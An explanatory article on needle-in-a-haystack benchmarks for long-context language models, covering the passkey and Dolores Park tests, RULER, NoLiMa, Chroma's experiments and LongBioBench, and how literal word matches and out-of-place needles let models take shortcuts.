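# Needle-in-a-haystack tests for language models and the shortcuts that incoherent filler text allows

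## How a needle-in-a-haystack test works

A needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a language model can find one fact in a long text. The tester inserts a sentence stating the fact (the needle) into the text (the haystack), then asks the model a question that only the needle answers. The tester repeats this with haystacks of different lengths and needles at different positions to see how length and position affect whether the model finds the fact. Developers have used the test since late 2023 to support claims about how much text their models can handle, and strong models now score at or near 100% on its simplest forms.

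### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, and the instructions, documents and question all have to fit inside it. In November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo offered a 128,000-token window. By March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, Anthropic was selling the full 1-million-token windows (about 750,000 words) of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at the standard price.

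Attention carries information from one part of the window to another. For each token, the model scores every earlier token based on the similarity of two internal vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A token with score s gets the weight exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens in view. The model then mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. Information from the needle reaches the answer when the tokens at the end of the prompt put enough weight on the needle's tokens.

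A needle token needs a larger lead in score to stand out in a longer text. Suppose, as a simplified case, that one needle token stands among 99,999 tokens of filler (haystack text unrelated to both the question and the needle), and that all the filler tokens have the same score. To receive half of the total attention weight, the needle token must score higher than each of them by the natural logarithm of 99,999, about 11.5. Among 999 filler tokens, a lead of 6.9 would be enough. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and across successive layers, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, either raising the needle's score or lowering the scores of the tokens around it makes the needle easier to find.

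Attention also takes a lot of computation because the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Much of the history of the needle test comes from attempts to avoid that computation.

### From the passkey to Dolores Park

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) made one such attempt in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*. Their method cuts the text into blocks of 50 tokens, adds a marker token to each block, and lets the model attend only to the blocks whose markers score highest. They used a passkey task to show that the model could still reach a particular spot in a long input.

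The prompt opens with a statement that important information is hidden in irrelevant text. The filler that follows is a repeated sequence of five short sentences, starting with "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow." The needle is placed somewhere in this filler and gives the pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, twice. The prompt ends with the question and the first words of the answer, so the model only has to supply the number. Mohtashami and Jaggi ran 50 prompts at each length, with a new number and position each time, and counted an answer as correct if the first integer in the model's first 100 tokens was the key. LLaMA 7B, which was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, found the key in prompts up to slightly beyond that length and failed completely on longer ones. The version they had fine-tuned with marker tokens still found the key with high accuracy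 at 32,000 tokens.

The task suited the narrow engineering purpose of checking whether any information from a distant block reaches the end of the prompt, because the random number occurs nowhere else.

In November 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt applied the same idea to commercial models, and his version gave the test its name and made it popular. His haystack consisted of essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about startups and programming. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". Kamradt (2023) published the code in *Needle In A Haystack*, which dates the first two runs to 8 November for GPT-4, with its 128,000-token window, and 21 November for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, with its 200,000-token window.

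His result slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show both grids. For GPT-4 he tried 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and 15 depths, where depth is the needle's position in the haystack, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end. Recall was 100% in most of the 225 cells. It began to fall in long inputs when the needle was between 10% and 50% depth. The Decoder reported that the problem occurred above 73,000 tokens and between 7% and 50% depth, and that GPT-4 found a needle at the very start at any length. The Claude 2.1 grid had 35 lengths and 35 depths, with the depths spaced more closely near the start and end of the text. Claude 2.1's accuracy declined progressively as the input grew, though Anthropic later attributed much of the decline to the model's reluctance to answer from a sentence as odd as the needle.

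Both maps deserve some caution. Kamradt ran only two trials per cell at the larger lengths for GPT-4, so a model that finds the needle nine times out of ten would look perfect in most of those cells. A user of OpenAI's developer forum reran the Dolores Park test and reported in *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K* that GPT-4 found the needle every time at the lengths and depths tested. The early failures evidently depended on details of the set-up.

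### One run, step by step

For example, a tester might want to know how well a model finds a 25-token needle, about the length of the Dolores Park sentence, at 40% depth in a 100,000-token context.

The tester first joins enough filler to exceed the target length, then cuts it to 100,000 tokens. In practice the filler must be slightly shorter, to leave room for the instructions, the question and the answer; Kamradt's code reserves 200 tokens for these by default. The tester then inserts the needle after token 40,000. If that point falls in the middle of a sentence, the script uses a nearby sentence break instead. The needle makes up 0.025% of the text, and about 60,000 tokens of essay separate it from the question at the end.

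Next the script sends the whole text to the model with a question, such as what the best thing to do in San Francisco is, and collects the answer. There are two main ways to score it. If the needle contains a number or a code, a program can search the answer for that exact string, which takes little compute and requires no judgment. If the needle contains a statement that the model might reword, a second model can grade the answer against the needle, as GPT-4 did for the Claude 2.1 run. The second model can accept paraphrases, but it also makes grading errors.

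The score sets the colour of one cell in a heat map, usually on a scale from red to green. The map has input length on one axis and needle depth on the other, and the tester repeats the test for each combination. The finished map can show patterns that a single average would not, such as a band of failures in the middle of long inputs.

### Several needles and other haystacks

Testers soon began planting more than one needle. Kamradt's code has an option that puts the first needle at a chosen depth and spaces the others evenly through the rest of the text. If the first of ten needles is at 40%, the next are at 46% and 52%, and the last is at 94%. LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications with language models, extended this code and found that GPT-4 retrieved the needles near the end but missed those near the beginning.

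The most systematic set of variants came from a team at the chip company NVIDIA. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, wrote needles in a fixed form that assigns a "special magic number" to some word. The word is the key, the number is the value, and the question gives the key and asks for the value. Because the form is fixed, a program can produce as many needles as it likes and swap the parts:

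- The haystack can consist of the passkey task's noise sentences, of Paul Graham's essays, or entirely of other needles.
- The key and the value can be words, seven-digit numbers, or random codes of 32 digits.
- The text can hold several needles with different keys, several values for one key, or several keys that the model must look up at once.

Needles with the wrong key act as distractors that relate to the question but do not correctly answer it. Eight of the benchmark's 13 tasks are retrieval tasks of this kind. In the other five, the model must follow a chain of variable assignments (one task), pick out the most common words in a list (two tasks), or answer questions from a set of paragraphs (two tasks). Hsieh and colleagues used 500 examples per task and length, and checked each output for the expected strings. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which its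 average score over the 13 tasks stayed above 85.6%, the score of the older Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens.

The table gives scores at 128,000 tokens for six of the 17 models tested, each with an advertised context window of at least that size. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much less capable than today's.

| Model | One needle, repeated noise | One needle, essays | Average of all 13 tasks | Effective length |
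|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.4% | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.2% | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.8% | 99.6% | 66.6% | 64K |
| Yi 34B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 32K |
| Qwen2 72B | 96.6% | 56.4% | 53.7% | 32K |
| LWM 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | under 4K |

LWM 7B is the most extreme case. It found the single needle every time at 128,000 tokens, but its average over the whole suite was already below the bar at 4,000. This is partly because it is a weak model that does badly at harder tasks, so the last column does not measure the effect of length alone. But GPT-4 and Yi 34B passed the bar comfortably on short inputs and fell below it on long ones, while their single-needle scores did not change.

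The tests in the first two columns of scores use the same form of needle and question and differ only in the haystack. For most of these models the change made little difference, and Llama 3.1 70B if anything found the essays slightly easier, but Qwen2 72B lost 40 points. Repeated noise may be an especially easy haystack for some designs. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes models that store what they read in a kind of dictionary. When they were run on the repeated noise, the smaller model's dictionary stopped changing after 14 repetitions and the larger model's after 21. Any further filler left the model in exactly the same state.

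Changing the needle also affects the score. Yi 34B was almost perfect with word-and-number needles but did worse with other forms, and worst with the 32-digit codes, which it sometimes failed to copy in full. Asking it for eight needles at once instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points.

### Why developers still run it

The test remains a routine check on new attention designs. Most of these designs save computing resources by skipping, merging or discarding parts of the earlier text, and the test quickly shows what information is lost. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, a model that attends to a sliding window of recent text found the needle only when it was within the last 256 tokens. The heat map shows a strip of success along one edge and zeros everywhere else, as expected from the design.

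The test can also reveal subtler losses. DeepSeek-V3.2 reduces computation by attending to only some of the tokens, and *HISA* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of selecting them on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek's own method, which scores every token separately, was near perfect. Selecting whole blocks of text takes less computation, but it missed needles in the middle of the input. The paper's proposed method first selects promising blocks and then scores the tokens inside them, and it came close to the accuracy of DeepSeek's.

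DeepSeek-V4 merges neighbouring tokens into compressed entries. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Weak Spots*, filled 128,000-token prompts with about 16,000 key-value pairs and asked the model for one near the middle. Accuracy differed by as much as 40.2 percentage points depending on where the pair fell relative to the boundaries of the compressed groups, so moving the pair by a token or two could determine whether the model found it. A heat map that samples depth in steps of several percent is too coarse to detect these differences.

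When Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the winner depended on whether the exact-match scoring program ignored quotation marks at the start of an answer. Their method beat the model's built-in selector by 86.3% to 84.0% when the program ignored them, but lost by 73.2% to 76.8% when it did not.

However, single-needle tests no longer distinguish well between good designs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the test is simple enough for strong models to saturate. In the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), six variants of one model scored between 97.5% and 100% on RULER's single-needle tasks at 128,000 tokens, but between 42.5% and 90.5% on the task of following variable assignments.

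### From finding the needle to using the window

The test is uncontroversial as a basic check that a model can retrieve text from its context. It becomes controversial when people conclude that a model can use its whole context window because it finds the needle at every length and depth. This conclusion assumes that the needle is representative of the facts a user might want from a long document, so that a model that finds the Dolores Park sentence at 40% depth would also find a contract clause there. It also assumes that using a document is mostly a matter of finding facts.

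Hsieh and colleagues rejected this inference from the outset, writing that the test captures "only a superficial form of long-context understanding". Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report by a company that makes a search database for AI applications, challenged the broader assumption that a model handles its ten-thousandth token as reliably as its hundredth. Across 18 models, performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

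A failed needle test is much better evidence than a passed one. A model that fails to report a plainly worded sentence from the middle of its context window is unlikely to do anything harder with that part of the text, unless it found the sentence and declined to repeat it. A pass shows that the model can use information from that position in its answer, but not how it found the information. The needle may have been easy to find for reasons that would not hold in an ordinary document. In that case the model has taken a shortcut, which is a way to get the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

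Even a very weak model can earn a perfect score. *First Passage Attention* (2026) hid passkeys in the text of books, and a small experimental model retrieved every one at six lengths up to 16,384 tokens. The same model scored close to chance on most of the standard tests of language and everyday reasoning it was given. Those tests use short passages and do not measure how well a model reads a long document, but a model that does so poorly on them is unlikely to understand a book.

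### Three kinds of incoherence

Many of the suspected shortcuts involve incoherent text. "Incoherent" can mean three things here, which need not occur together.

The needle may differ from the surrounding text in topic, style or form. Advice about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park is out of place in an essay on startups, and a "special magic number" would be out of place in any text. A model might pick out such a needle as an oddity before taking the question into account.

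The question may be about a subject that the rest of the haystack doesn't cover. If only one passage in 100,000 tokens mentions San Francisco, the model can answer a question about the city by finding the passage on that subject. It doesn't have to tell that passage apart from distractors, which are other passages that look like answers.

A haystack can be coherent or incoherent. In a coherent haystack, the sentences follow logically, as in an ordinary document. The passkey filler is incoherent because it repeats the same few sentences. A tester can also make an incoherent haystack by randomly shuffling the sentences of a real text.

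The passkey task is incoherent in all three ways. The Dolores Park test is incoherent in the first two, but each of Graham's essays still reads as an essay. A RULER haystack made entirely of needles is nearly the reverse, because the needle looks like every line around it and every line resembles an answer to the question, but the lines have no logical order. Comparing scores between these tests therefore does little to show what caused a difference. When essays replaced the noise sentences, Qwen2 72B fell from 96.6% to 56.4%, but the haystack had gained logical order, gained a far larger vocabulary and stopped repeating, and any of these changes could account for the drop.

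## Finding the needle by matching the words of the question

In most needle tests, the question repeats much of the needle's wording. A model can then find the needle by searching the text for the question's words, even if it would not have recognised the same fact in other words. These shared words are called literal matches. Some researchers have traced which parts of a model do the matching, and others have removed the shared words to see how much the score depends on them.

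### Copying what comes after a match

A language model runs many attention calculations side by side, called attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024. Some of them, called induction heads, specialise in continuing repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head directs attention to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which writes into each token's vector a record of the token before it. The induction head compares the new A with these records, and the earlier B gets the highest score because it carries a record of A. This procedure doesn't depend on meaning, so it also works on random strings.

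The Dolores Park test suits this procedure very well. A model that begins its answer with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" has written the first nine words of the needle, and it can complete the answer by copying the words that follow them.

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy the needle into the answer. They ran about 600 needle tests on each model. Each time the model wrote a token of the answer, they checked whether a head's strongest attention fell on that same token inside the needle. A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle got a retrieval score of 0.9. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and they called these retrieval heads.

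Masking 50 of the top retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With all its retrieval heads masked, one model recommended a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich and park mentioned in the needle. With only some of them masked, it recalled the sandwich but left out the park. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found a sharper difference using a needle that gave a secret passphrase. Masking 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

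These experiments show how the head copies the answer from the needle, but they provide less evidence about how it finds the needle. Bayram warns against equating retrieval heads with induction heads, because an induction head responds to repeated tokens, while a retrieval head copies whatever distant passage is relevant to the query.

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the 16 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that sent the most attention from the question to the answer. When a word of the question also occurred in the text, these heads put 8.99% of that word's attention on the token right after the match. Other heads put 0.38% there, and chance would give 0.05%. The equivalent heads in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B attended to the matching word itself. So the heads in both models were finding words from the question in the text. Masking the 16 heads lowered Llama's score on a set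 of RULER-style tasks from 82.5 to 54.4. When random heads from the same layers were masked instead, the score was typically 79.3.

The selection method may exaggerate how much these heads rely on matching words. Ma and colleagues picked them with RULER-style tasks, in which the question usually shares words with the evidence, which favored heads that match words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) similarly criticizes the copying score, which can miss heads that retrieve by paraphrase or reasoning. Models probably have other ways to find a passage, but they have little need for them in the needle test.

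### Nine words out of ten

Kamradt's default question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Nine of its ten words, all but "What", also appear in the needle, eight of them consecutively and in the same order.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measured word overlap in several benchmarks using ROUGE-1 precision, which here is the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage holding the answer. The original needle test scored 0.905 and RULER's single-needle tasks scored 0.571. The paper also introduced a benchmark of the same name, short for "no literal matching", which scored 0.069, or about one word in fourteen.

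ROUGE is a crude measure because it counts "the" and "Francisco" equally, although only "Francisco" narrows the search. One rare word can help locate the needle as much as nine common ones. A RULER question scores lower than Kamradt's, but it still contains the key, which in the single-needle tasks usually appears in the text only within the needle.

Some testers increase the overlap on purpose. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) used an "easy mode" in which the needle contains the question as well as the answer. Its models were small, with 760 million parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions. Ordinary transformers of this size scored perfectly in easy mode up to their training length of 16,384 tokens, but sometimes failed when the needle held only the answer. The easy-mode needle also shows the model what an answer looks like. This helps a model that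 hasn't been trained to answer questions, so part of the gain may be unrelated to finding the needle.

### When the answer comes before the match

In Kamradt's needle, the answer comes right after the words that match the question. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this "forward retrieval" and suspect that it makes the test easier, because an induction head copies the token that follows a match.

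"Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context" tests models on contexts of about 32,000 tokens, using tasks that give them an exact string to search for. In the database task, the model gets an ID and must report the label and description that come after it. In the code task, it gets a line from the body of a Python function and must report the function's name, which comes before the line. All eight models scored higher on the database task. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.6% on the database task and 66.1% on the code task. LongAlign 13B, from a series of models that was near perfect on the needle test, scored 82.9% on the database task and 50.8% on the code task.

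The tasks differ in more than direction. Lines of code may resemble one another more than database IDs do, and the database task was marked leniently, with credit for either the label or the description. The comparison is consistent with copying forwards being easier, but it cannot show how much easier.

### Taking the words away

NoLiMa is a needle test whose questions share few words with their needles. A typical needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is which character has been to Dresden. The two sentences have only the word "to" in common, so the model has to use the fact that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden to find the needle.

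The Dresden question is a one-hop question because one association connects it to the needle. A two-hop question about the same needle asks which character has been to the state of Saxony. The model must connect the opera house to Dresden and Dresden to Saxony. Other needles rely on common sense rather than geography. For example, the model can infer that a character described as vegan does not eat fish.

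The haystacks consist of short passages from books, joined in random order. Modarressi and colleagues tested 58 question-needle pairs, placing each needle at 26 depths in each of five haystacks, for 7,540 tests per context length. The characters' names vary, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the right name.

A model might fail such a test because it lacks knowledge of the Semper Opera House. To allow for this, each model gets a base score from texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. This score is the average of the model's best results for each question-needle pair across the three lengths. The effective length is the longest context at which the model keeps at least 85% of its base score. GPT-4o, for example, had a base score of 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length is 8,000.

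RULER uses the same score threshold for every model to determine effective length, while NoLiMa sets the threshold relative to each model's own short-context score. A weak model can therefore have a long effective length on NoLiMa if it is equally weak at every length. Effective lengths from the two benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model.

| Model | Advertised window | Base score | Score at 32K | Share of base score kept | Effective length |
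|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 97.0% | 79.8% | 82% | 16K |
| GPT-4o | 128K | 99.3% | 69.7% | 70% | 8K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2M | 92.6% | 48.2% | 52% | 2K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128K | 97.3% | 42.7% | 44% | 2K |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200K | 87.6% | 29.8% | 34% | 4K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10M | 81.7% | 21.6% | 26% | 1K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 76.7% | 14.2% | 19% | 1K |

Eleven of the 13 models in the main comparison, all except GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell below half their base score at 32,000 tokens. The contrast with the ordinary needle test is sharpest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 100% on single needles at 128,000 tokens in tests by Hsieh and colleagues.

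Ma and colleagues reran NoLiMa on the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with fewer needle placements and got results close to the original ones. The model scored 31.7% at 8,000 tokens, 15.5% at 32,000 and 1.4% at 128,000.

Another test used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 picked 2,048 tokens from the text, and Llama answered from those alone. On the RULER-style tasks at 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 66.0 this way, close to the 69.4 it got by reading everything. On NoLiMa it scored 9.0% at 8,000 tokens and 0.3% at 32,000. Matching words is therefore enough to find most of the needles in the RULER-style tasks but almost none in NoLiMa.

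### Hops, word order and reasoning

Two-hop questions were harder than one-hop questions, and the gap widened as the text grew. The needle's position also mattered less for two-hop questions. In long texts, one-hop scores were lowest when the needle was in the middle, as in earlier tests, while two-hop scores fell even when it was near the edges of the context.

Modarressi and colleagues also wrote each needle in two orders. In the default order, the name (the answer) comes before the landmark (the clue), as in the Yuki sentence. In the inverted order, the landmark comes first, as in "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives." Models did worse on the inverted needles in long texts, so putting the clue before the answer does not always make the task easier.

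Modarressi and colleagues explain the difference between the default and inverted needles by the fact that attention runs only backwards. In the default needle, Yuki's name comes before the opera house, so the tokens for the opera house can take in information about Yuki. If the question later leads the model to the opera house, the name is available there too. In the inverted needle, the opera house comes first, so its tokens contain no information about the name, and the model has to find the name another way. An induction head avoids this problem by attending to the token after a match, but it needs a match. The two findings are compatible if forward copying helps mainly when the question contains the words to copy from.

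Letting a model reason in writing before it answers helped, but accuracy still fell sharply in long texts. On NoLiMa-Hard, a subset of the ten hardest question-needle pairs, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 99.9% in short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Reasoning could in principle restore a literal match, because a model that lists Dresden's landmarks before searching would eventually write "Semper Opera House" and could then look for those words. But the model has to think of the right landmark, and nothing in the question indicates that the needle is about a landmark.

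### Putting the words back

NoLiMa differs from Kamradt's test in more than word overlap, so something else could have caused the low scores. To check, Modarressi and colleagues reworded the questions to match the needles and kept the needles and haystacks the same. Llama 3.3 70B had averaged 42.7% on the normal questions at 32,000 tokens. It stayed close to perfect at that length when asked directly which character lives next to the Semper Opera House, so neither the books nor the needle's form had caused the decline.

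Another version of the test listed possible answers in the question. The model still had to connect Dresden with the opera house, but it could now search for the names. This also recovered most of the loss. The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that finds a listed name in a planted sentence may guess that name without making the connection.

Literal matches can also mislead. In a third version, the haystack contained a distractor, a sentence that mentioned the question's keyword, such as "Dresden", but said nothing about where any character had been. GPT-4o's effective length dropped from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Because the distractor shared a keyword with the question, it competed with the sentence containing the answer for the model's attention.

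The arithmetic of attention may explain why length does so much more damage when the question and the needle share no words. In the simplified case from the previous section, a needle token needs a score lead of 6.9 to receive half the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 10.4 in a text of 32,000. Identical words have very similar vectors, so their match may easily reach both thresholds. "Dresden" and "Semper Opera House" are related but less alike, so their match may reach only the lower one. Modarressi and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms, saying that attention has more difficulty as the text grows, but they measured answers, not attention scores.

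### Newer models

The NoLiMa results are old by the standards of the field, but an appendix to the paper added models from 2025. GPT-4.1 had an effective length of 16,000 tokens, twice that of GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout, advertised with a window of 10 million tokens, had an effective length of no more than 1,000.

Scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 32K* leaderboard had one entry, MiniCPM-SALA, an open model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, with a self-reported score of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 scored higher, at 79.8%, so the leaderboard is little evidence of what the best models can do. The best models may well have closed much of the gap since.

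Small open models still score poorly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on NoLiMa and on RULER's multi-key task, which hides one key among many similar ones. Averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, their NoLiMa scores were between 11.5% and 28.5%. They scored between 66.0% and 99.6% on the multi-key task, even though that average included contexts of 64,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B had the widest gap, with 99.6% on the multi-key task and 16.1% on NoLiMa. Apparently, a model that has the exact key to search for can usually find it even among thousands of similar ones.

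### Does NoLiMa test knowledge instead?

Chroma objects that NoLiMa also tests outside knowledge. By its count, 42 of the 58 question-needle pairs (72.4%) require facts that are not in the text, such as the location of a museum or an opera house. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks those facts, rather than that it needs the question and the needle to share words.

The base score rules out the simplest form of this objection for GPT-4o, which got 99.3% of the questions right in short texts and so knew where the opera house was. It still had that knowledge when the text grew to 32,000 tokens. Missing knowledge could explain some of the errors by Llama 3.1 8B, whose base score was 76.7%, but its fall to 14.2% is far too large to explain that way. The base score uses the best of three short results for each pair, so it is slightly too high and exaggerates the later decline a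 little.

A subtler form of the objection still holds, because a model can use a fact more easily when the opera house is mentioned a few lines from the question than when it has to search a whole book for that mention. NoLiMa measures searching and using the fact together, so it doesn't show how well a model would do if the question only paraphrased the needle and required no outside fact.

Zhang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that finding the needle is a large part of the problem. Their method alters the position signals so that sentences the model's own attention marks as relevant seem closer to the question, while leaving the model's weights and the text unchanged. This raised the NoLiMa average of Qwen2.5 7B from 28.5% to 46.1%, and that of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B from 18.6% to 35.6%. The models learned nothing new, so at least that share of the failures came from not using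 a sentence they could have understood.

A more direct approach is to choose needles that need less outside knowledge. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses only two of NoLiMa's common-sense groups and asks the model to cite the needle as well as answer. Some versions add a second needle that either agrees with world knowledge or contradicts it. A model that follows the contradictory needle must be working from the text and not from memory.

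### Similarity by degrees

In experiments from July 2025, Chroma tried to remove the outside knowledge and to treat the link between question and needle as a matter of degree. It tested 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, though not every model in every experiment. It ran each combination of needle and haystack at eight input lengths, with the needle at 11 depths. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, after Chroma had adjusted the model's instructions until its judgements matched those of human markers more than 99% of the time on about 500 sample answers. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, which is not ideal, but the high agreement leaves little room for favouritism. Chroma sells search databases, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, but it did publish its code.

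For the similarity experiment, Chroma used two haystacks, Paul Graham's essays and a collection of research papers, and wrote one question for each. The question for the essays was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Chroma searched the haystacks to make sure they did not already contain an answer, then wrote eight needles that answered each question, some worded much like the question and others less directly.

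Chroma measured how close each needle was to the question by turning both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computing the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Averaged over five embedding models, the cosines ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the needles for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for those for the papers.

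In short inputs, the better models found even the needles least similar to the question. As the input grew, their scores fell faster for the less similar half of the needles than for the more similar half. The needle's depth made no notable difference. Since the models had found the same needle with the same question in a short text, the added filler must have caused the failures. This supports NoLiMa's main finding with a test that doesn't depend on what a model knows about Dresden.

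Chroma's experiment does not isolate literal matching, though, because embedding similarity reflects both shared meaning and shared words. The second most similar needle for the essays, which describes weekly writing as "the best writing tip I received from my college classmate", contains nine of the question's twelve words. Chroma did not compare needles that were equally close in meaning but differed in word overlap. With only one question and eight needles per haystack, some other feature of the wording could also have affected the results.

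The one exception to the pattern came when Chroma planted the needles about research papers in Graham's essays. The strongest models then did well at every length, and the similarity between question and needle hardly mattered. Those needles, unlike the essays around them, were about software for ranking search results.

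## Needles that do not fit the surrounding text

Chroma's needles about search software may have been easy to find in Graham's essays because they didn't belong there. Most needle tests use out-of-place needles like these, which a model might find by their oddness, with little need to understand the question. In an ordinary document, the fact a reader wants is usually surrounded by similar text.

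In an example from nrehiew's blog post *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, the sentence "The special magic number for XXX is 12345" abruptly interrupts a Graham essay arguing that a bad economy is no reason to put off founding a startup. Researchers use many needles of this type. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024) combined 69 city names with random seven-digit numbers to produce sentences such as "The special magic Paris number is: 2243738", and translated them into several languages. Bayram hid a passphrase of five random characters in public-domain books.

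A random code is a good needle because a model can't have memorised it in training, but it will also look out of place in a novel.

### How oddness could help

In the standard test the question comes after the haystack, so a model processes the needle before the question. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and a magic number in the middle of an argument about startups is hard to predict. The vectors for those tokens may encode that they were unexpected, and later tokens may therefore give them extra attention, whatever the question is.

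An out-of-place needle could also be easy to find because the haystack contains no distractors. After reading a question about a magic number, the model can look for text about magic numbers, and the needle is the only such text in an essay on startups.

Both advantages disappear when testers surround the needle with text of the same kind, so testers who change only the haystack have trouble distinguishing the two.

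There is some evidence that models notice oddities without being asked to. Chroma asked models only to make exact copies of texts that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere, such as "apples" in a long run of "apple". Claude Opus 4 often remarked on the discrepancy before copying the text, mostly in texts of 2,500 words or more, and in one case offered to correct the word.

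This only weakly supports the idea that oddness helps in needle tests, because one changed word in a uniform sequence stands out much more than a strange sentence in an essay. Copying also takes the model through the text word by word, while answering a question does not.

### Biographies hidden among biographies

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongBioBench, a benchmark that uses short biographies of fictional people as both needle and haystack, so the needle fits the surrounding text.

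A program writes each biography from a full name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, hobby, university, degree subject and the city where the person works. It draws first names, middle names and surnames from lists of 100 each, and birth dates from 1950 to 2001. It then fills in six sentence templates, always in the same order. In the standard version, every sentence repeats the full name, as in "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting."

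A biography is about 105 tokens long, so a 2,000-token context holds about 15 of them and a 128,000-token context about 1,250. The standard question asks for one attribute of one person, whose biography is the needle in a haystack of other people's biographies.

Harder versions require attributes of two, five or ten people at once, reword the sentences, or turn each biography into a first-person introduction that gives the name only at the start. Other tasks need some reasoning, such as working out the difference between two people's ages. Yang and colleagues used 800 examples per test and accepted only exact matches.

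Almost all of the 18 models were near perfect at 2,000 tokens on every task except one designed to be hard, so failures in longer contexts come mainly from the added length. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both failed the standard questions when they weren't given the biographies, as expected for questions about invented people.

Yang and colleagues call their haystack coherent, by which they mean that the needle fits in with it. The biographies do not follow from one another, so a tester could put them in any order. Graham's essays are more coherent in the sense that their sentences follow logically.

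### The same biographies among essays

To measure how much the fit matters, Yang and colleagues kept the information needed to answer each question but replaced the rest of the biographies with Graham's essays, calling this version "bio-in-a-haystack". Models scored lower when the needles were among biographies than when they were among essays. The gap was 7.9% when the question asked for one attribute, and 28.3% and 88.9% in harder conditions. Yang and colleagues concluded that models "exploit incoherent cues as shortcuts when faced with harder tasks".

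The experiment covered very few models. The discussion mentions only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small Alibaba model with a window of about 1 million tokens, and the graph caption adds a second small model, InternLM. The experiment apparently made the task harder in two ways, by asking for more facts while keeping to plain retrieval, and by changing the task while keeping to two facts. The discussion attributes the 28.3% and 88.9% gaps to "larger retrieval scopes", which suggests questions about several people, but it doesn't give the number of people or the context lengths.

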